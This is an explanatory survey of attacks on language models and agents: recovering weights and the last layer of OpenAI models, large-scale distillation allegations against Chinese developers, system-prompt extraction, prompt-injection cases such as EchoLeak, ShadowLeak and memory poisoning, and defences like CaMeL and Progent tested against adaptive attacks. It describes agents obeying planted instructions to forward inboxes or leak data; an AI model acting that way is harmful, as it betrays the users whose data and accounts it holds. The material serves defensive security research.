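The standard for a good copy depends on what the attacker wants it for. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Matthew Jagielski and colleagues distinguish the goal of accuracy, which is how often the copy gives the right answer, from that of fidelity, which is how often it matches the original's answer, including when that answer is wrong.

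Suppose the original labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. A copy that labels all 100 correctly is more accurate than the original but has a fidelity of only 90%, while a copy that makes the same ten mistakes has a fidelity of 100%. Someone who wants a free or competing product would prefer the first copy, but someone planning an attack on the original needs the second to find the original's mistakes.

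A substitute trained on the original's answers can reach good accuracy but not perfect fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues point out that training involves randomness, some of it from the graphics processors, so two runs on the same data give different models. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all of the original's training data and settings, and the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity.

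To do better, the attacker has to calculate the weights, as with logistic regression. This works for small networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces joined at kinks. For example, a network with a single unit might compute 3 × max(0, x − 2). Queries at 3.00 and 3.01 return 3.00 and 3.03, so the slope there is 3. A line with that slope through those points reaches zero at x = 2, where the kink is, and the attacker then has the whole function. In a larger network, the kinks show where each unit switches on. Jagielski's group used this method to recover a network that agreed with the original on every test sample and every adversarial example they transferred.

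*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why exact copying doesn't scale to large language models. The attack depends on changing an input by tiny amounts, such as from 3.00 to 3.01, which tokens don't allow. Language models also use smoother units, without the sharp kinks the attack relies on, and contain components it can't handle. They are orders of magnitude larger than any network researchers have copied exactly, and their interfaces round the outputs, which hides small differences.

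### The last layer of a language model

Carlini's group started from the output end instead. Just before it picks the next token, a language model has reduced the text so far to a list of h numbers, where h is called the hidden width. It multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits to probabilities:

$$\text{logits} = W\cdot g(p), \qquad W \text{ has } l \text{ rows and } h \text{ columns.}$$

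Here p is the prompt and g(p) is the list of h numbers. The vocabulary size l is much larger than the hidden width h. For the smallest model in Meta's first LLaMA family, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096, so for each output the model computes 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers.

This makes the outputs redundant, which lets an attacker work out h. In a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of two, the first logit might be the first hidden number, the second logit the second, and the third logit their sum. Three prompts might then return (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 4) and (2, 5, 7). The attacker learns nothing new from the third output, because it equals 2.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. Every later output will also be a combination of the first two, so all the outputs lie in a plane within three-dimensional space. The number of independent directions among the outputs,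 called the rank, is the hidden width h.

To find a real model's hidden width, h, the attacker collects outputs for more than h random prompts and counts the independent directions among them. Rounding makes this count slightly inexact, so Carlini and colleagues measured how much the outputs vary in each direction and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, they got 2,047. On GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden width of 768, they got 757, and later found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

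The same calculation recovers W, except for an unknown h-by-h matrix that mixes its columns. An attacker can't completely remove this ambiguity by looking at outputs, because a different W would produce exactly the same logits if the model's hidden values were transformed to compensate.

Commercial interfaces did not return all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens to steer the output. An attacker could combine these two features to recover the other logits. For example, if the attacker adds 20 to the logit of an unlikely token and it comes out 6 above that of the model's usual top token, its original logit was 14 below. One query can compare four tokens with the top token in this way. To find a hidden width of 2,048, the attacker needs at least 2,048 logits for each of 2,048 prompts,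 or about 4.2 million logits. That takes roughly a million queries.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
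| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the group not to publish the last two. The group recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers suggested, among other measures, that providers stop customers from using the bias option and log probabilities in the same query. As with the classifiers of 2016, hiding part of the output makes copying harder but not impossible. The researchers' best attack without log probabilities needed about 15 times as many queries per logit, and it still relied on the bias option.

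The attack recovers only the last layer, which in the LLaMA model above would contain 131 million numbers, about 2% of the model's seven billion. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to recover more, because everything before that layer is non-linear, and they know of no immediate practical use for the layer they stole. For security, the result is mainly a warning about interfaces, since combining two harmless-looking options exposed weights that the company meant to keep secret.

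### Copying by training

Most of the copying that developers complain about is distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. This is extraction aimed at accuracy. Developers also distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they complain when competitors distil those models without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had identified them from IP addresses, request details and infrastructure, and in some cases from what other companies had seen. The requests concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model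 within 24 hours of the model's release. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports similar complaints from two other American developers. Google said that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, and OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then made the accusation official in a memo that referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International.

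Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity up to August. The table compares Anthropic's two sets of allegations. The later figures come from a Hong Kong news report, unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
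| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; bought records of Claude conversations |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may be due to better detection. The number of accounts is a poor guide to a campaign's size. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports just over 3,500 accounts for the Alibaba campaign, which works out to some 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with about 700 in February.

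Anthropic alleges that some of this traffic came from customers' requests, not from prompts the developers had written for the purpose. It says Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from customers of its Kimi assistant to Claude in ten days and showed them Claude's replies as Kimi's own. It also accuses DeepSeek of forwarding requests from people who used third-party coding tools. If this is right, the customers are victims too, since their data went to a company they had not chosen. unwire.hk reports that the exposed data included working login details for an organisation linked to Russia's defence ministry.

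Earlier in September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI had published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

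The advisory is careless in places. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first version of R1. They also accuse Moonshot of taking a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of that class, and unwire.hk reports that Z.ai was the company that targeted Fable. Anthropic was describing selected cases and may have left out a second one, but its report doesn't clearly support the agencies' claim.

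### What the accused say

China's Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the accusations groundless and an attempt to smear China. Moonshot had denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

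Nobody disputes that distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic says so in its February post. The dispute is over whether these companies used false accounts to get around Anthropic's terms and its ban on customers in China, and over how much the data they collected improved their models. Server logs can show that somebody sent 151 million requests, but not how much the answers improved Qwen, Alibaba's model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the data.

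Anthropic also has an interest in concluding that copying contributed a lot to the quick progress of Chinese models, because it competes with their developers and supports American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that this progress depends in significant part on copying, so critics are wrong to take it as proof that the restrictions don't work. This may be true, but the evidence about accounts and traffic is stronger, because other companies saw some of the same activity on their own systems.

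### Defences, as measured by the defenders

Distillation is hard to block because each request can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a prompt looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. In one case, a network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

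NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to detect such patterns, share information about them, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that distillers already check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such measures.

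Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut would still have left the Alibaba campaign with some 15 million exchanges, almost as many as the three campaigns Anthropic described in February combined. A 99% cut would have left it with 1.5 million.

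The estimate also includes only the harvesting that Anthropic detects or can infer. If a distiller learns to pass for thousands of ordinary customers, the count falls just as it would if the distiller had stopped.

OpenAI has concentrated on protecting its models' reasoning, the record a model makes as it works through a task, which customers don't normally see. Its 30 September post, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, described an effort to extract this reasoning. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, traced related activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and stopped it by 28 July.

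OpenAI linked a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether a single actor was behind all of them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI gave no success rate either, so it is unknown how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded.

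A second post, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, followed on 20 November with the results of an internal test. The attacks adapted to the system's responses, so this was a better kind of test than most that developers had run on defences against prompt injection. OpenAI used six models as attackers, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

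| What the attack tried to extract | Success on GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success on GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The model and its safeguards both changed between the two columns, so the figures don't show how much the safeguards contributed. The results also depend on the strength of the attackers, as they did for Google's swarm. A campaign that gets through 0.2% of the time still succeeds about twice in every thousand attempts. But OpenAI also limits how many attempts a distiller gets by closing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

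The closest thing to an outside check concerns an earlier round of fixes. In early July, independent researchers found ways to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and told the companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the same attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the findings. This confirms that the companies fixed those particular holes, but it is a static test, so it provides little evidence about whether a distiller could find new ones.

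Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't stop anyone from training on its visible answers. To measure how much difference hiding it makes, OpenAI trained two versions of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version saw the exact reasoning, while the other saw what a customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the version with the exact reasoning usually did better. After a further round, it did better only when both versions could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other version did better with less. The hidden reasoning therefore has some value to a copier, but in OpenAI's tests the version that never saw it did not fall far behind.

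### The operator's prompt and tools

Copying a model harms the company that developed it. An agent often also has an operator, a business that builds its product on someone else's model. The operator has other things to lose, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that the software puts before every conversation) and the tool definitions (each tool's name, what it does and what values it needs). For example, the system prompt of a shop's refund agent might state the largest refund it may grant without asking a manager. A customer who reads that figure knows how much to ask for, and a competitor who reads the whole prompt can reuse the shop's work without paying for it.

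People sometimes also use "model extraction" to mean getting an agent to reveal its system prompt and tool definitions, but this has little in common with the attacks above. A model's weights never appear in the text it reads, so an attacker has to infer them from a great many outputs. The system prompt and tool definitions are in that text on every turn, so the model can repeat them in a single reply, and the attacker doesn't need to solve equations or train a substitute. The main uncertainty is whether the reply is genuine, since a language model can also invent a plausible prompt. A tester who has the real prompt can compare the two, but an outsider may find it hard to tell.

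The defences against distillation do little to protect the operator's system prompt. They are designed to detect huge volumes of similar requests, but someone may need only one conversation to extract the prompt. The developer also loses nothing that would give it a direct reason to investigate.

Stolen tool definitions could also help an attacker write an indirect prompt injection, which has to make the agent call a function with the right name and values. An attacker with the definitions would know some of what participants in the second Gray Swan competition knew and real attackers usually don't. How much this helps is unclear. Hofer's tests on GPT-5 suggest that knowing the agent's job matters, but they didn't separate knowledge of the tools from knowledge of the tasks. Many agents also use widely available tools, whose definitions anyone can look up without stealing them.

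### Does a copy make the original easier to attack?

A copy of a classifier can clearly help an attacker evade the original. Tramèr's group named evasion as one use of a stolen model, and Papernot's group had already used a substitute model to craft inputs that fooled commercial image classifiers. With an exact copy, like those Jagielski's group made of small networks, any input that fools the copy also fools the original.

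There is much less evidence for language models. Carlini and colleagues thought that knowing the last layer might improve other attacks, but left that question to future work. The closest thing to a test comes from Zou's group, who optimised suffixes on Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT's outputs. But the suffixes also worked on PaLM 2, so it is hard to say how much distillation contributed. Hofer's group saw transfer within the Qwen family, but this doesn't answer the question either, because models from one family have much more in common than a model and its distilled imitation.

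A distilled model may well be a poor substitute for the original when developing attacks. Distillers want accuracy, so they collect good answers to ordinary coding and tool-use tasks, whereas an attacker needs a copy that matches the original on strange inputs, like the borderline ones that Papernot's method collected. Distillation also doesn't seem to guarantee that the copy will resist attacks as well as the original does. Anthropic thinks copied models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Kimi K3, which the American agencies say Moonshot trained partly on Claude's outputs, was one of the easiest models for Google's swarm to break. Attacks found on such weak targets seldom transfer to strong ones.

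Records of tool use show how Claude responds to what its tools return, and indirect injections exploit this behaviour. A student model trained on millions of these records may pick up some of it. An attacker who has the student's weights could then use gradients to study that behaviour, which Anthropic doesn't let anyone do with Claude itself.

Researchers could test this by searching for injections on Kimi K3 and on an open model that is about as easy to attack but whose developers never trained on Claude, then trying both sets on Claude. If the injections from Kimi K3 worked more often, that would be evidence that distillation had made it a better substitute for Claude. The second model might be hard to find, since Anthropic and the American agencies between them accuse the developers of most of the leading open models of distillation.

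Even a good substitute would be of limited use to an attacker who can query the original. Google's swarm needed at most 320 tries per scenario, so collecting millions of exchanges to build a copy would take far more queries than it saved. A copy is more useful to an attacker who expects the developer to notice failed attacks and close the account, because the developer can't see tries on a private copy. If the copy's weights are public, someone else has already paid for the queries needed to build it, so the attacker doesn't have to.

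## How injected text becomes an action, and what limits it

The damage a misled model can do depends on what the software around it will carry out. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper on controlling agents' permissions, gives an example. A user asks an agent to do whatever is in an email from Alice headed "TODOs for the week". In that email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to Slack. The agent looks up the user's Slack name and reads the 20 latest emails. One of them, written by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The model outputs a call to the mail tool with that address and the contents of the inbox, and the software sends the message. The agent then posts the summary, so the user sees a finished task and may never notice the theft.

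Research on classifiers and jailbreaks mostly concerns prompt-level risk, which is the risk that an attacker's text changes what a model says or decides. Tool-level risk is the risk that the changed decision becomes an action on data, money or systems. Tool-level risk depends on the agent's permissions, which can be changed without modifying the model.

Suppose the same model makes the same mistake in three agents, obeying a stranger's email each time:

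| What the agent may do | Result of the mistake |
|---|---|
| Read mail and show the user a summary | The agent has no tool for sending mail, so the call fails |
| Read and send mail | The inbox goes to the attacker |
| Read mail and make payments | The attacker asks for money instead, and gets it |

As a rough formula,

$$\text{expected harm} = \Pr[\text{model obeys}] \times \Pr[\text{software acts} \mid \text{model obeys}] \times \text{damage}.$$

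If the email reaches 10,000 users and the model obeys it 2% of the time, each version of the agent makes 200 wrong calls. All 200 fail in the read-only agent, but in the second agent 200 people lose their mail. A test of the model alone would give all three agents the same score.

The agent's task can also affect how often the model follows injected instructions. Narisetty and colleagues tested attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with no defences in place. No attack succeeded on office tasks, where the model mostly had to look things up, but 58% succeeded on Slack tasks, where the user had already asked it to act.

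### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described this failure in a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority for one purpose and the user got it to use that authority for another.

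An agent that forwards an inbox to a stranger is in the same position. The attacker can't log in to the user's account, but the agent can, and it sends the mail with the user's credentials. The mail server accepts the request because the credentials are valid, so stronger passwords wouldn't help.

The classic remedy is to attach authority to each request. If the compiler had relied on write permission supplied by the user along with the file's name, it would have failed to open the billing file. This is harder with an agent, because a function call looks the same whether the user or the attacker's email prompted it.

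### Dangerous combinations of permissions

An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, proposed this rule of thumb in June 2025 and called the combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to give the agent instructions, or no way to get the data out.

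Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule, the Rule of Two, in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, the agent should be supervised, which might mean that a person approves its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also applies to an agent that could delete files or move money.

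A company can check both rules by reading a list of permissions, which is a practical advantage over testing the model. The agent in the Slack example has all three properties, and removing its tools for sending mail and posting messages would leave it with two. But two can still be enough for some kinds of harm, since an assistant that reads strangers' mail and the user's files, and can only answer the user, can still give a false answer that the user acts on. The rules also depend on somebody recognising every way an agent can communicate, which is harder than it sounds.

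### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's mail and documents. In February 2024, according to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found that a phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox for sensitive information and put it in a link, in characters the user couldn't see. Clicking the link sent the information to the attacker's server, just as opening attacker.example/?code=4821 sends the number 4821. The attack worked only if the user clicked. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in July 2024.

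Researchers at the company Aim Security then found a version that needed no click, which they named EchoLeak. Its entry in the public register of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks it down into parts that give roughly this sequence:

1. The attacker sends an email to an employee. The attacker needs no account in the organisation.
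2. Copilot retrieves the email together with the organisation's own material.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email and collects data from beyond it.
4. The model writes the data into a web request, which goes out without any action by the employee, and the attacker reads it at the other end.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers, so the case is evidence that theft was possible in a widely used product, but not that it happened. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the vulnerability, describes it as the first zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system.

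Because of how the product handled Copilot's answer, the data could leave without a tool for sending mail. A reviewer who checked Copilot's tools against the Rule of Two could easily have classified it as an assistant that only reads and answers.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could read a user's Gmail and open web pages. The attacker sent an email with visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox, put it in a web address, and open that address. Opening a web page sends its address to whoever runs the site, so an action that looks like reading can also leak data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers might not have seen it. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no evidence of real victims.

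### Steps, memory and other agents

A classifier test has one input, one output, and a known correct label. In ShadowLeak, searching the inbox and opening a web page were both normal actions for the agent, so a test that judged each action separately might have passed both. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), one of the main differences between agents and plain language models is that harm can come from a combination of actions, each of which the agent was entitled to take.

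An agent's memory can let an attack unfold over weeks. The agent reads a document in one session and saves a note based on it, then acts on that note during an unrelated task in a later session. Neither session need look unusual on its own. Chu cites an attack called MINJA, whose developers reported getting false entries into an agent's memory in 98.2% of attempts using only ordinary queries. Splitting an attack across sessions also gets around the Rule of Two, which applies to one session at a time. The later session may contain no outside text, only the agent's own notes.

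None of the 116 papers that Chu surveyed offered a benchmark for attacks that develop across sessions. Chu categorized the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain. The survey introduces its opening examples as production incidents, but it describes only what an attacker could do and doesn't name a victim.

Agents also read messages from other agents. If one agent obeys a planted instruction, it can pass the instruction on, and the next may trust it more because it came from another agent. Greshake's self-spreading email worked in a similar way in 2023. But dividing work among agents can also limit an attack. When Shi, He and colleagues gave AgentDojo's tasks to a coordinator and six specialised agents, attacks succeeded slightly less often than on single agents. They think this was because the specialised agents were isolated from each other, which also made them slightly worse at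 the tasks.

### Injections on the public web

To find out what prompt injections people outside research are trying, Google's threat-intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* dates Google's blog post on the results to 23 April 2026. The teams used software to find typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI", then used Gemini to assess whether the text was out of place on the page, and had people check the remaining results. Most of the matches were articles about prompt injection.

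Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as telling the assistant to change its tone. Some sites told assistants how to summarise them, or tried to get their own business recommended. One site lured AI readers to a page that never stops loading. A few injections tried to steal data or told the agent to delete the user's files, but Google considered them crude and unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the better methods that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so this could be a small number of pages.

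In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) did a similar search of about half of the October 2025 archive, some 1.2 billion addresses, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. That is about eight pages in a million, though they call the practice widespread. (Their headline figure of 15,300 includes injections from targeted searches of two other databases.) Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the archive themselves, often to keep AI systems away from their content or to expose those systems. The most common wording in the whole collection was an instruction to the model to return random numbers.

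They also tested whether such text works by having 13 models summarise pages containing injections, in 5,200 trials. Some smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text. When the page kept some of its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The models had no tools, so these figures measure only prompt-level risk.

Both searches looked for known phrases on public web pages, so they would have missed well-disguised attacks and attacks like EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, which began with an email to a chosen victim. The results suggest that untargeted attacks on the open web were rare and mostly clumsy up to early 2026, but they can't show how common targeted attacks are.

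### Harm with no instruction to obey

AutoDojo's fake bill got past PIGuard and contained no instructions to the agent. It supplied false data, as in ordinary invoice fraud, and could have fooled an accounts clerk too. A model that ignored every instruction from strangers would still be vulnerable, because it has to get the account number from some source, and that source could be false.

Some failures don't involve manipulating a model. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, leaked 1.5 million access tokens through an exposed database, according to a report by the security company Wiz. Anyone who found the database could read the tokens directly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) cites that report but lists the leak among cases of prompts leaking.

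An agent can also misread an amount, or send a file to the wrong person because two people share a first name. A limit on payments or a list of approved recipients reduces the damage whether the wrong action came from such a mistake or from injected text. Detectors and training against injection address only the injected text.

### Separating the plan from the data

The case for putting defences outside the model comes largely from the history of SQL injection. Websites used to paste visitors' text into database commands, so attackers typed pieces of commands. According to Narisetty and colleagues, engineers solved this by switching to parameterised queries, not by getting better at recognising malicious text. These queries fix the structure of the command before the visitor's text goes in, so the database treats that text as a value whatever it says. Language models have no such separation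 between the command and the text it handles.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe as long as they and their defences rely on current models, and proposes building agents that can do less. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. One way to follow this principle is to have the agent fix its list of actions before it reads any untrusted input.

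CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, does this with two models and an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs programs. Suppose the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: open the file, find the payee and the amount, make the payment.
2. A quarantined model reads the file and returns the payee and the amount. It cannot call tools.
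3. The interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter checks a policy. It might, for example, require the payee to come from the user or from a list of known accounts.

An instruction in the bill to forward the inbox has no effect, however persuasive it is, because the program has no such step and the privileged model never receives the bill. The bill can still supply a false payee, and CaMeL will pay the attacker if its policy accepts any account number found in a bill.

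CaMeL makes agents less useful, but estimates of how much vary widely. Narisetty and colleagues cite a result from CaMeL's developers, who found that o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. No injection within the developers' threat model succeeded, but CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues, who used other models and left out AgentDojo's office tasks, measured far bigger losses. With CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini fell from 66.7% to 26.3%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 89.5% to 38.6%. Weak models may be bad at writing a whole program in advance, but DeepSeek-v4-Flash did very well without CaMeL, so weakness alone is a poor explanation for the losses.

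Alice's to-do list shows a more basic limit. The user wants the agent to do what the email says, but the privileged model would have to write the program without reading the email. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence. The usual answer is to ask the user to confirm the action, but people who get many such requests stop reading them.

CaMeL's developers also showed that CaMeL can leak information indirectly. Suppose a program opens an outside web page only if a private file contains a certain word. Whoever runs the page learns whether the word is there, even though the program sends nothing from the file. The developers don't claim that CaMeL prevents false summaries either.

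### Rules for each tool call

Progent puts a check between the agent and its tools without changing the agent. A policy lists the calls the agent may make and the values it may use, and Progent blocks everything else. In the Slack example, the policy eventually allows the agent to read the 20 most recent emails and to send Slack messages to the user's own account. It has no rule for sending email, so the attacker's call fails even though the model has obeyed the attacker.

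The difficulty is getting the right policy, since the agent can't know at the start that it will need Slack. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as new information comes in. Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that policy P allows. For each proposed policy P′, a solver (a program that settles logical questions) checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

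If a new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, somebody has to approve it. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model that writes the policies.

The solver can detect that a change adds permissions, but not whether the addition is legitimate. Adding Slack to follow Alice's list and adding outgoing mail to follow the attacker's email are both expansions, so the approver has to judge which is legitimate.

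On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi, He and colleagues ran these tests with software that approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee about approvals did not contribute to the results. Progent still enforced each policy strictly, but a language model chose the policy. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval, which is encouraging, although a reviewer in a security experiment probably pays more attention than a busy office worker.

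*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its policies, that people make mistakes when writing them by hand, and that planted text may cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver's check now catches such loosening, but if approval is automatic, the looser rule still takes effect.

### What happened under attack

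Nasr's group broke twelve defences in 2025 but tested none of this kind. Ma and colleagues did, using AutoDojo to test CaMeL, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. DRIFT plans the agent's actions from the user's request and uses a model to check for departures from the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value in it comes from untrusted content. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, with the detector PIGuard for comparison.

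| Defence | User's tasks completed, no attack | Success of the fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues required it to return a new text. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better. On the other four models, AutoDojo's success rate against CaMeL was at most 1.8%, and every success was on a travel task. DRIFT was the only one of these four defences whose failures more than doubled under the adaptive attack on GPT-4o-mini. It is also the only one that uses a model to check, as it runs, whether text conflicts with the user's task.

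Progent did much worse on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. It reduced GPT-4o-mini's task completion without an attack from 46.7% to 6.7%, and AutoDojo's attacks still succeeded in 12.7% of cases. With ROPE, the agent completed 43.3% of tasks and 2.9% of attacks succeeded, but ROPE comes from Ma's own group, so an outside test would be useful. Ma's group left out CaMeL because it would have needed extensive new policies. AgentDyn's developers had tested CaMeL and reported that it stopped every attack but the agent completed no tasks.

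AutoDojo's attacker had no information about which defence it faced, but in 2026 Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack specifically for Progent. It targeted the model that writes Progent's policies. The injected text presented the attacker's action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised, to get the policy model to permit it. Qwen2.5-7B served as both the agent and the policy model.

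| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think the disguise made the text sound less like an order, so the agent was less likely to follow it. AutoDojo's attacker had the same problem with PIGuard when it could see the detector's scores. The low average may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to Progent. The office tasks also provide no evidence about the defence, since no attack on them succeeded even without it. Narisetty's group used one hand-written template against one weak model, on eight user tasks from each area. Their company is building its own products on this type of defence.

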